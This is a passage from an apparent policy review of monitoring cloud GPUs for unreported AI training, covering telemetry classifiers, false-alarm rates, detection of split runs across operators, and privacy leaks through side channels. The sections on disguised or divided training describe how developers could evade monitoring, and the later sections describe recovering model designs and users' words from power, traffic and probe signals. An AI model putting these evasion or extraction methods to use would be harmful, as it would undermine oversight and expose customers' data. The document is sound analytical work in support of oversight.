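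They also checked one of the nine readings, the chip's power, by using a smart plug to record the power of a whole desktop computer while it ran 49 workloads. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to 0.97 watts at the plug, so the chip's power sensor seems to track real changes well.

### More detailed counters and the Wave system

Nine readings are a small fraction of what a chip can record. *Optimas* (2026), a study of how to make GPU programs faster, collected more than 1,200 counters with Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for examining programs in detail. These counters record, for example, how many instructions of each type a program executed and how many bytes it loaded.

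*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used counters of this kind to check inference. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 counters and separates one family of them from another. The code released with the paper, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks more specifically whether the model that ran was at least, or at most, as large as claimed. It relies on how the arithmetic in each matrix multiplication depends on the model's dimensions. In the tests, the claimed size was 25% above or below the true one.

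The minimum-size check would suit a customer who pays for a large model and suspects that the service has substituted a smaller one. An operator could also use an estimate of model size to convert tokens into operations for compute accounting. But many developers keep their models' designs secret, including the dimensions. More detailed counters also come closer to revealing customer content.

Collecting detailed counters also slows the work down. A chip can record only some of them at once, so Nsight Compute often runs the same piece of a program several times to collect the rest. Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's slowdown at 1,200% to 5,300%, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. No operator could run such a tool continuously on a customer's job. A brief sample might be practical, since Wave's minimum-size tests needed only two generated tokens, but the operator would probably need the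 customer's cooperation to take one.

### Earlier work on MIT's supercomputer

Before governments set compute thresholds, researchers were already trying to recognise workloads from routine readings. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) published monitoring logs from a shared research cluster at MIT, including processor and GPU use, memory and physical measurements. The logs were meant to help data centers schedule jobs, find wasted capacity, predict failures and identify policy violations. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022) invited researchers to build classifiers from the logs. It reported that the GPU part of the cluster had 224 machines, each with two Nvidia V100 chips.

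*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provided labels showing which of ten neural-network models each of 3,430 jobs used, and tested some initial classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari cite this work as evidence that telemetry can separate machine learning from other computing when nobody is hiding what they run. But a classifier that learned these labels would distinguish one network from another. An operator looking for training needs to distinguish it from other uses of the same network, such as serving users.

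The MIT data also make it easy to commit a common mistake in testing classifiers. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 series of GPU readings, and every series from the same job has the same label. If some of a job's series are used to fit a classifier and others to test it, the classifier can score well just by recognising the job. Rahman and Tajdari avoided this by keeping all the readings from a run together when they split the data.

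### From readings to a probability

Rahman and Tajdari found that the simplest way to look for training, checking how hard the chip is working at a given moment, doesn't work. They measured arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, for 286 inference and other forward-only configurations on an H100. About 35% fell within the range typical of training. Prefill could match training almost exactly. Generating the reply was easier to distinguish from training because it requires much more reading from memory.

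The classifier therefore uses how the readings change over time. It divides them into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 numbers, or features, for each window. Most are ordinary statistics, such as the average, spread and maximum of each reading. Others describe patterns, such as how closely the power resembles its value 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier, whether memory use is growing, and how much of the time the chip is idle.

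These features go into a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount, and is built from a different random sample of the examples. The average of the trees' outputs is the estimated probability that the chip was training. The operator chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, above which to raise an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to choose a lower threshold than an operator that doesn't want to accuse its customers.

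The version they recommend for practical use has two stages. The first uses every feature to determine whether the workload is machine learning. If it is, the second distinguishes training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, because those depend partly on the chip and the size of the model. A large model answering questions can easily draw more power than a small one in training.

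One-second averages worked poorly in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of a power meter because one reading per second is too slow to follow a training step that lasts about a second. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier presumably does better because it has eight other readings and doesn't need to detect the rhythm of individual steps.

### Accuracy on ordinary workloads and new chips

Rahman and Tajdari completed 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip.

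| Category | Runs | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | 180 runs of ordinary supervised training, 224 spread over several chips, 42 of LoRA and 421 of disguised training |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image classification and 39 of other tasks, such as speech recognition |
| Other | 185 | 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 idle and 14 miscellaneous |

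The classifier labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (recall), with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. These figures cover 26,496 windows from the 1,396 runs that produced at least five readings, including disguised runs. Another method based on decision trees scored 98.1%, so the choice of a random forest mattered little. A simple weighted sum of the features scored only 89.8%, which suggests that recognising training depends on combinations of readings.

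Operators keep buying new chips, so Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on each of nine GPU models after fitting it to data from the other eight. It made no mistakes on eight of the models and was right 99.4% or 99.8% of the time on the ninth, the B200 (the paper gives both figures). The classifier was less accurate on new models when fitted to data from only one. When fitted to one data-center chip, it was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but when fitted to a consumer chip, it was often less than 50% accurate on data-center chips. An operator would therefore need examples from several of its own chip types before relying on the classifier for a new one.

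This is good evidence about new hardware but weaker evidence about new programs, because many of the same programs had also run on the other eight hardware models. Cloud customers constantly bring new code, so a test that left out one undisguised workload at a time is more relevant to cloud operators. Average accuracy on the omitted workload was 97.6%.

Oddly, the classifier did better on unfamiliar chips than in the main test, probably because the chip test used only undisguised work. The classifier was also perfect on undisguised work when it had data from all nine models. For the main test, it had also been trained on hundreds of disguised runs, many of them designed to look like inference. That could have made it more likely to flag real inference, causing some of the false positives, although Rahman and Tajdari don't break them down. The current-probe classifier that Kimpson tested had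 the same problem, but much worse.

### Why three alarms in four could be false

In the test, the classifier had a false-positive rate of 3.06%, and 97% of the windows it labelled as training were training. The published rates imply that a little over half of all the windows came from training runs. An operator searching for unreported training would expect a much smaller share, so at the same error rates, more of the windows labelled as training would be false positives.

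Suppose the operator checks 1,000 workloads, of which 10 are training, and classifies each one once, with the same error rates as in the test. It correctly flags 98.9% of the 10 training workloads, which is about 10 alarms. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 990, which is about 30 alarms, so only about one alarm in four is correct.

| Training workloads among 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
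|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 3% |

The classifier's probability for a single workload needs the same correction. Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other workloads equal weight when they fitted the classifier. If it is well calibrated on that basis, an output of 0.9 means odds of nine to one in favour of training only where the two are equally common. Where one workload in 100 is training, the same evidence gives odds of eleven to one against training, or a probability of about 8% that the workload is training.

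Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but in the example with 10 training workloads, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1% without any loss of recall for half of the alarms to be correct. Checking fewer workloads would be more effective. An operator looking for runs near 10²⁶ operations can use billing data to exclude every customer without thousands of chips. If that leaves 20 workloads, including all 10 training runs, the classifier would produce about 10 correct alarms and on average 0.3 false ones. The operator could also investigate all 20, using the classifier mainly to decide where to start.

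Asking customers to declare their training helps less directly, by giving the operator specific claims to check. If a customer says that a workload is a public chatbot, for example, the operator can look for matching user traffic in its network records. But declarations also worsen the ratio of real cases to false alarms. If customers declare 8 of the 10 training runs, the operator can set those alarms aside, which leaves two real cases among about 30 false alarms.

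Watching for longer may not remove many false positives, because errors in successive windows are unlikely to be independent. If they were, three false positives in a row would occur only about 3 times in 100,000. But Rahman and Tajdari's windows overlap by half, and whatever causes an error is likely to persist. For example, an inference service that processes large batches at regular intervals will look just as much like training an hour later.

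The published rate could mean that every honest workload looks like training 3% of the time, in which case a majority vote over an hour would clear nearly all of them. It could also mean that 3% of honest workloads look like training all the time, in which case the operator would still have 30 false alarms after a month. Rahman and Tajdari report errors by window, so their rates don't show which is closer to the truth. But accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% as they lengthened the windows from 15 seconds to two minutes, which suggests that many of the errors persist.

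Combining readings from many chips has the same weakness, since readings from chips serving the same model can all lead to the same mistake. Longer observation is more useful when conditions change during that time. For example, a chatbot's load may fall at night while a training run continues at the same pace, so a day of readings could contain evidence that an hour of readings did not.

Investigating every flagged window would overwhelm an operator. A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so at the published rate each chip doing honest work would produce about 88 false alarms a day.

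### How the tests differ from real data centers

Every run used a single machine with at most eight chips, while developers train the largest models on tens of thousands. The largest model in a training run had 70 billion weights. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because their chips have to communicate so much, and the power swings in large training jobs support that view. But a group of chips doing only prefill could be hard to distinguish from one doing training, because the two workloads had very similar arithmetic intensity.

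A more serious gap, which Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge, is that the test data contained no inference service with many simultaneous users. Such services are probably the most common honest workload among customers large enough to interest a regulator. The 3.06% rate comes from other kinds of work, so the rate for these services could be much higher or lower. An operator could measure it fairly easily by running the classifier on services it hosts itself.

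The runs were also short. They averaged less than three minutes each, about 65 hours in total, so startup was a large part of many of them. Some of the classifier's features describe startup directly, such as how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds. Startup takes up almost none of a three-month run, and an operator that begins watching in the second month would miss it.

All nine GPU models are Nvidia products released since 2020. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make AI chips, with different counters and possibly different power behaviour. Google and Amazon use their own chips in their data centers, so a classifier that works only on Nvidia chips would miss a good deal of the computing at two of the largest operators.

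Better data would not settle what counts as training. Rahman and Tajdari classify LoRA fine-tuning as training because it updates weights. That is technically right, but an alarm about an hour of LoRA would do little to help a regulator find new frontier models.

Reinforcement learning, which mixes training with inference, is harder to categorise. Rahman and Tajdari's list of training types covers all 867 training runs and does not include reinforcement learning. The closest runs are disguised ones that mixed training with inference, some with up to 20 times as many inference batches as training batches. The classifier's data therefore includes mixed work, but those runs were designed to avoid detection, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning job may produce quite different readings.

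When the same chips alternate between generating outputs and updating weights, a 30-second window may contain only inference. The classifier would correctly label that window as inference, even though the job as a whole is training a model. An operator could treat a job as training if the classifier repeatedly detects weight updates, but repeated false positives could then cause an entire inference job to be labeled as training.

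When the two tasks run on separate chips, the chips that generate outputs never perform a backward pass. Their work is physically inference, so a classifier using data from those chips alone could not reliably connect them to training. The operator would have to look for the weight updates in its network records instead. It would also need a rule on whether the operations used to generate outputs count towards the training total, because that can't be determined from the counters.

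## How well monitoring holds up against disguised or divided workloads

Most of the accuracy figures so far are for customers who aren't disguising their workloads. A developer that wants to avoid a reporting rule could try to make its training look like other work, or divide a training run among several accounts or operators so that none has a reportable total. Researchers have tested ways to detect disguised training on real chips. A detailed proposal exists for detecting divided runs, but nobody appears to have tried it on a working cloud.

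### Why the disguise in the test has to be unfamiliar

Rahman and Tajdari tested their chip-counter classifier in five rounds. In each round, they invented new ways to disguise training, measured how often the classifier caught the disguised runs, and then added those runs to its training examples. By the end, they had 20 kinds of disguise.

The first version of the classifier, trained only on undisguised workloads, did well on unfamiliar workloads of that type but caught one kind of disguised training only 6% of the time and another not at all. Once the classifier had examples of a particular kind, it caught that kind 100% of the time. That result is weak evidence of how it would perform in use, because a developer can invent a disguise that the operator has never seen.

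Rahman and Tajdari therefore left out one kind of disguise at a time, trained the classifier on honest workloads and the other disguises, and tested it on the one left out.

| Disguises left out of the examples | Training detected |
|---|---|
| 18 kinds, where the disguiser does not know the classifier | 95.2% on average |
| All 20 kinds, including two where the disguiser knows the classifier | 92.2% on average |
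| Those two kinds alone | 43% and 87% |
| The four kinds that used several chips | At least 99.6% |

(A later paper by Gargiulo and Kulp gives the average as 98.2%, which is actually the classifier's accuracy in its main test.)

The averages probably overstate how well the classifier would perform in practice, because a developer would not pick a disguise at random. The detection rate for the most effective of the 18 kinds was only 59%, and a developer who could test several disguises against a copy of the classifier would use whichever worked best. To create the other two kinds, Rahman and Tajdari let the disguiser study the classifier's internal workings. Some of these disguises evaded the previous version of the classifier up to 94% of the time, so an operator has good reason to keep its own version secret. Rahman and Tajdari say that more rounds are needed to learn whether a classifier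 gradually becomes resistant to an informed opponent or such an opponent can always evade it.

Even a 43% detection rate might be enough to catch a long run, since the classifier flagged only about 3% of windows from honest work. But as with false alarms, watching for longer would help little if the classifier flagged nearly every window of some disguised runs and almost none of others.

The 99.6% result for several chips matters most to a regulator because developers train frontier models on many chips. But the tests covered only four kinds of disguise and machines with at most eight chips, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive for a cluster of 40,000 chips.

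Some disguises also made the rest of the computer work harder, which raised its total power draw. On a desktop computer connected to a smart plug, the plug measured 68 to 80 watts more than the chip's power reading during undisguised AI and scientific work. With some of the disguises, the difference was 180 to 230 watts. An operator that metered the whole machine could notice this even if the chip's counters looked normal.

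### Disguised training and the current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp ran a similar test with their current probe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They made 680 recordings of four kinds of disguised training, using the same 17 models as before. With one kind left out of its examples, the classifier still caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four kinds, and 48% to 88% for the fourth.

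In a reverse test, the classifier trained on examples of every disguise, but with one model left out at a time. Detection of the hardest kind of disguise then rose to between 86% and 100%, so an unfamiliar disguise reduced detection more than an unfamiliar model did.

An added rule, which looks for the brief drop in current during a weight update, raised detection of the hardest kind of disguise to at least 98%. This figure deserves less weight than the others because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after seeing which disguise had escaped detection. They also tuned it to add no false alarms on their original recordings, but it added some on recordings they had kept out of the tuning.

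A detection rate is useful only alongside a false-positive rate, since a classifier that labelled every workload as training would never miss any. In Kimpson's later test, the version fitted to disguised training mislabelled ordinary prompt processing, so some of its success against disguises may come from a general tendency to over-label workloads as training.

### What disguise costs

In Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements on four models, disguising the training cut its speed by 28% to 69%. A developer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours to do the same amount of training.

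The table applies these losses to two runs on H100s at 34% utilisation, with an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The larger run is at the executive order's general threshold, and the smaller is at its threshold for models trained on biological data.

| | No disguise | 28% slower | 69% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations: chips needed for 90 days | 38,000 | 53,000 | 125,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations: cost | $165 million | $230 million | $540 million |
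| 10²³ operations: chips needed for 90 days | 38 | 53 | 125 |
| 10²³ operations: cost | $165,000 | $230,000 | $540,000 |

For the large run, the extra chips may be a bigger problem than the money. To disguise the run and still finish in three months, the developer has to find up to 87,000 more chips, and the operator will see them on the bill. The disguise can hide what the work looks like, but it makes the developer a larger customer, and operators have the most reason to question their largest customers. If the developer keeps to 38,000 chips, the disguised run takes four to ten months.

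For the small run, however, a company that could pay $165,000 could quite possibly pay $540,000, and 125 chips would attract no attention at a large operator. The cost of disguise therefore offers little protection under rules that cover small runs, such as those for biological models.

Rahman and Tajdari call the economics of disguise "unviable at frontier scale", but don't calculate what disguise would cost. Their judgment seems reasonable for a company racing its competitors. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall about threefold a year. If so, even the disguise that adds the most computation would set a developer back by only about 13 months. A government that cared more about secrecy might accept that delay.

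All these losses are for models with 4 billion to about 20 billion weights on a single H200. The losses could be greater on a large cluster, where one slow chip can delay thousands of others, or smaller if developers found more efficient disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp also note that the disguise hardest to detect limits what the training can achieve.

### Adding up the parts of a divided run

In finance, structuring means splitting a large transaction into smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold. Researchers call splitting up a training run this way "compute structuring". If a developer divided a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five operators, each would see 2 × 10²⁵ and none would have anything to report.

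Heim and colleagues consider a run divided among one operator's data centers fairly easy to spot, because that operator has all the records. The customer might open several accounts under different names, but *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) expects operators to look for this, as they probably already do to stop people getting around their terms of service. If the run is divided among several operators, somebody has to combine their records to detect it.

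Seferis and Fist set out a method for doing so. It rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten operators can host the training of a frontier model.
- Operators can record the chips, duration, network bandwidth and outside traffic of each workload without reading content.
- Operators know who their customers are.
- Operators report large workloads to each other or to a central body, using identifiers in place of customers' names.
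- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. (Seferis and Fist put the typical time at about 100 days.)

The method first sorts workloads. If a customer declares that it is training a model, the operator accepts the declaration. Otherwise, the operator compares the workload with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines. A workload above all three counts as training, and one above only some counts as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first threshold at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level in the executive order, so that the parts of a divided run still exceed it.

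The second step adds up each customer's suspected training. It combines workloads that ran one after another, then those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data, and then both groups together. It flags the customer for inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold or if the combined rate of computation is high enough to train a frontier model within about three or four years. Seferis and Fist regard slower training as safe because the rest of the field would have moved on by the time it finished.

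The best argument for this approach is that a developer can disguise training by adding other activity but cannot remove the arithmetic that training needs. The method relies mainly on how much computation a workload uses, so it doesn't have to recognise training from its pattern. Dividing a run into consecutive parts doesn't help the developer either, because the rate of computation stays the same.

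But relying on size also flags large inference services. To perform 10²⁶ operations in three years, a customer needs only about 3,100 H100s at 34% utilisation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, enough for about 5,000 clusters of that size. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect few companies to be large enough to be flagged. An operator could use a classifier to decide which flagged customers to inspect first, but the results would then depend again on how well the classifier handles disguised workloads.

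Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is likely feasible, but this conclusion depends on their five assumptions. They do not test the method on a deployed system or report how many divided runs it would catch.

### Operators, identities and pooled reports in 2026

The first assumption counts operators that could host a whole frontier run, but many more could host part of a divided one. Even a whole run of 10²⁶ operations would need only about 6,300 H100s if the developer took the full 18 months. Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centers hold about 300,000 H100-equivalents each, less than 2% of the world's stock. Epoch AI doesn't say how many companies own the rest, but very likely more than ten could spare 6,300.

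Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important. That is fair if every operator takes part, but a single large operator outside the scheme could host the part of a divided workload that monitoring misses. They recognise that getting the US, the EU and China to cooperate is mainly a political problem.

Operators record most of what the second assumption requires, but they don't always keep it long enough. Crusoe and Google usually keep technical records for much less than 18 months, so adding up workloads over that period requires someone to keep a summary of each one. Payment records are kept longer and could show the total computing used, but not whether two clusters were exchanging data.

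Identity looks like the weakest of the five. The method adds up workloads by customer, so it can miss a run split among companies that appear unrelated. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that buyers of AI chips already use shell companies to hide who owns them. Software that searches corporate records for hidden links helps, but can fail when those records are incomplete. Replacing names with identifiers adds another difficulty, because every operator has to give the same customer the same identifier.

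Nobody has yet built the pooled reporting system. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud operators report each customer's total operations to the US Commerce Department or an accredited auditor twice a year. They think this would probably need a platform for operators to share information, like those banks use to detect fraud. They rate such audits as moderately effective and estimate that the audits could start within about a year. But as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips, so the main legal basis for requiring these reports was missing.

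Reports every six months would also be slow enough for a developer to start and finish a 90-day run between two of them. That delay might be acceptable for enforcing a limit on sales to particular customers, but not for stopping a run in progress.

Operators also have commercial reasons to be careful about what they share. A rival could use a list of customers and their chip-hours to decide whom to approach and what to offer, and Heim and colleagues warn that sharing such a list could raise antitrust problems. A central body that received operators' reports and returned only alerts would avoid much of this. It could also match the records when one operator sees data leave for an outside address and another sees the data arrive.

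### Training across distant sites

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if the parts of a training run could train with almost no data passing between them, because nothing in the traffic would connect them. Many small parts would be harder to find than a few large ones. They thought such training unlikely because the experiments they knew of used only four sites and models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. Those experiments had already cut communication about 500-fold by letting each site train alone for many steps before combining the results.

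The models are now much larger. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

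Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) went further in *Covenant-72B*, training a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's older Llama 2 70B. Participants combined their results every 30 steps and compressed what they sent more than 146-fold. With these settings, each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes at a time. Over the whole run, each uploaded roughly 4,400 times less than if it had sent full gradients at every step.

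That much data is still detectable, but it weakens the argument that the traffic would be massive. Seferis and Fist would set their data threshold a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of conventional training. The threshold would now have to be at or below the low end of that range, where it would also catch more of the ordinary transfers between a company's sites.

They also expected the exchanges to come at regular intervals, which would help an operator recognise them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper behind Google's experiment, describes sites that work at their own pace and send pieces of the model in the background. Google designed this to keep training going when hardware fails, but it presumably also makes the exchanges less regular.

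Traffic between training sites is also no longer suspicious in itself. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that OpenAI and Google had already used several data centers to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, although its publisher, Epoch AI, expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. As multi-site training becomes normal, an operator that detects a link between sites will also need to know whether the customer has declared it.

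Dividing a run still wastes computing. Epoch AI reports that, with the kind of training behind the 500-fold saving, going from one site to eight is about equivalent to losing a third of the computing. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites suggests that a run would need six times as many operations. A developer therefore does better with a few large parts, which are the easiest to find. If it divided 10²⁶ operations into ten equal parts, each would be ten times the 10²⁴ threshold for suspicion.

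The method doesn't work for projects that train in the open with volunteers. Kryś and colleagues call these runs "decentralised" to distinguish them from runs that one company coordinates across several sites. Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips could join the Covenant run, so an operator renting out a machine with eight of these chips would have seen an unremarkable customer. Adding up each customer's workloads would not have revealed the run, because the customers were different people.

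The Covenant run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/200 of the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch AI found that the largest runs of this type had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training grew fivefold. It doubts that they will catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. But they could cross a fixed threshold without catching up, and at 20-fold a year, a volunteer run would reach 10²⁶ operations around the end of 2027.

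## What usage data gives away about customers, and how to report less

The main argument for monitoring usage records is that it intrudes less than reading customers' code and data. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine chip readings "privacy-preserving" because an observer who collects them never touches the weights, training data or training settings. That reasoning leaves out what the observer could infer from the readings. Researchers have recovered model designs, and in a few cases users' words, from signals that contain no content.

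The risk depends mostly on how detailed a signal is and whether operators record it.

| Signal | Level of detail | What it can give away | Do operators normally have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Monthly total | Size and timing of a customer's projects | Yes |
| Network flow records | One entry per transfer | How a customer divides a model among chips | Often |
| Power and temperature | Up to about nine readings a second | Which of several known models is running | Often |
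| Packet sizes and timing | One entry per packet | Topics of users' conversations | Only if they capture it specially |
| Expert selections | Several entries per token | Users' text | No |
| Current in a chip's power cable | Millions of readings a second | Type of workload | No |
| Electromagnetic signals | Up to billions of readings a second | Model design and, on small devices, some weights or words | No |

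### What a competitor could learn from a bill

Monthly chip-hours reveal nothing about users' conversations, but they are commercially sensitive because a rival could use them to estimate the size of an unreleased model. Suppose a rival had learned, before Llama 3.1 405B came out, that Meta was using 30.84 million H100-hours to train one model, or about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations at 34% utilisation. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and a common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, so the total is roughly 120 times the square of the number of weights. The rival would have estimated 555 billion weights, which is 37% above the actual 405 billion but close enough to show what class of model to expect.

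A sudden rise in chip-hours could reveal a training run months before the developer announced a model. Some customers' totals are also politically sensitive, such as the leaked figures on the Israeli army's use of Azure.

Flow records also reveal technical details of a customer's workload. Jiang and colleagues note that customers hide their machine counts and parallelism settings from operators for privacy reasons, but LLMPrism recovers both from traffic.

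### Identifying a model from power and temperature

Ordinary chip readings can show which model a customer is running if the observer already has example readings from that model. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* tested whether classifiers could distinguish 26 versions of ten neural networks from 60 seconds of readings, taken nine times a second. One classifier was right 93% of the time on readings from the middle of a job and 82% on readings from the start, when many programs are still loading data. These scores may be too high if readings from the same job appeared in both the training and test data. The classifier used only 28 summary numbers computed from each minute's 3,780 readings, so condensing the readings does not necessarily hide the model.

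In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) used only the power draw of a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to tell whether particular scientific programs were running, with up to 97% of identifications correct and 95% of runs found.

Another customer may be able to do the same. Operators sometimes divide one chip among several customers. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) found in *Energon* that a customer with no special privileges could read the power and temperature of the whole chip. They identified which of four families a language model belonged to with 89% average accuracy, using two minutes of readings taken seven times a second. They could also tell individual models apart within two of the families. Accuracy stayed about the same when other work was running on the chip. They then used what they had learned about two image-recognition models to build stand-ins,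 and inputs designed to fool the stand-ins also fooled the originals about 93% of the time.

The language test covered only eight public models, the largest with 3 billion weights, and the researchers had 100 recordings of each. A secret new model would not match any of these examples, though its readings might still indicate its size. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose restricting the sensors to administrators, or switching at random between versions of a model that behave alike but have different designs. Nvidia told them that customers with sensitive work should turn the telemetry off, including on shared chips. That would protect customers from each other, but it would also remove the readings that a monitoring scheme needs. Letting only the operator read the sensors would give customers the same protection and keep the readings available for monitoring.

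### Inferring conversation topics from encrypted traffic

A chatbot usually sends its reply in pieces as the model generates them. Encryption adds only a fixed amount to each piece's length, so the sequence of sizes and pauses depends on what the reply says. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this pattern reveals the topic to an observer who can record encrypted traffic but not decrypt it, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. An operator whose machines host the chatbot is in a similar position.

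McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version up to 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. The classifiers' scores combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of target conversations found, and 100% is perfect. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models. The lowest score was 71%, for an Amazon model.

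A real observer would probably be looking for something much rarer, so the researchers projected the results to a case where one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic. They projected that a classifier could find 20% of those conversations without a false alarm for the same 17 models, and half for eight of them. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the research, cautions that the amount and variety of the test data limit these figures.

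That caution matters because fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model are too few to reliably measure a false-alarm rate as low as one in 10,000. At that rate, a classifier monitoring 100,000 unrelated conversations and ten on the target topic would raise ten false alarms. If it found 20% of the targets, it would also raise two correct alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be right, compared with 100% if it raised no false ones.

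McDonald and Bar Or tested three remedies on GPT-4o-mini, which was especially vulnerable:

| Remedy | Classifier's score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to vary the size of each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These seemingly small reductions could matter more for rare topics. Another version of the test gave a score of 93.4% for the same model on Microsoft's service. At that score, the classifier was still projected to raise no false alarms when set to catch 5% of target conversations, but at 10% only about one alarm in 40 would be correct. Microsoft considers the random text enough to remove the practical risk on its service, and reports that OpenAI, Mistral and xAI have also deployed protections. Adding fake packets typically doubles or triples the traffic.

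An ordinary flow record would not support this kind of inference because it gives the total size of a transfer, not the size of each piece. But the total can still be revealing, and McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which the length of a reply helped show which language a user was translating into. Keeping only hourly counts of connections would avoid both problems.

### Recovering text from expert selections

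A mixture-of-experts model chooses a few experts for each token in every layer. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) found that these choices are often enough to recover the token.

They used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 24 layers that sends each token to four of 32 experts in each layer. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so a single layer's choice can carry up to about 15 bits of information. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits. Much of the information overlaps between layers, but the 24 choices together can easily contain enough to identify the token.

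Nuriyev and Kulp ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model and trained a second model to predict the tokens from the expert selections. On new text, the second model recovered 91.2% of tokens exactly. A simpler version that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%, so the surrounding tokens helped considerably.

The researchers assumed that the observer already had a complete record of the expert selections and could collect training examples from the same kind of model, and they tested passages of only 32 tokens. The result therefore does not show that an operator could read conversations from its power meters. In a data center, the experts may be on different machines, so detailed traffic records might reveal some of the selections. But a busy service processes many users' tokens together, which should make it much harder to separate one conversation from the rest.

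The simplest remedy is not to record the expert selections, or to protect them as carefully as the text. Nuriyev and Kulp also suggest adding dummy work or making the choice of experts slightly random. They found that errors in the record made recovery of the text less accurate but did not prevent it, and they did not measure the defences' downsides. A monitoring scheme doesn't need these records to estimate the amount of computing or recognise training.

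### What probes and antennas can recover

The most detailed signals come from equipment that operators don't normally use. The results come from conditions very different from those in a data center, so they may be less alarming than they sound.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered the designs of neural networks from radio signals that chips give off, at distances of up to 6 metres and through walls. In tests on five consumer GPUs, their system, ModelSpy, identified the boundaries between layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0% accuracy.

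Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, went further and recovered weights from a network with only two layers. They held a probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and took 20 billion readings a second. They also detected signals related to a language model's weights from a metre away, through glass, but describe that work as exploratory.

Users' words can leak in a similar way. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a probe against the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, running a model with 1 billion weights. They identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had produced. For words outside their examples, the correct token, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, was among their top 100 guesses 67% of the time.

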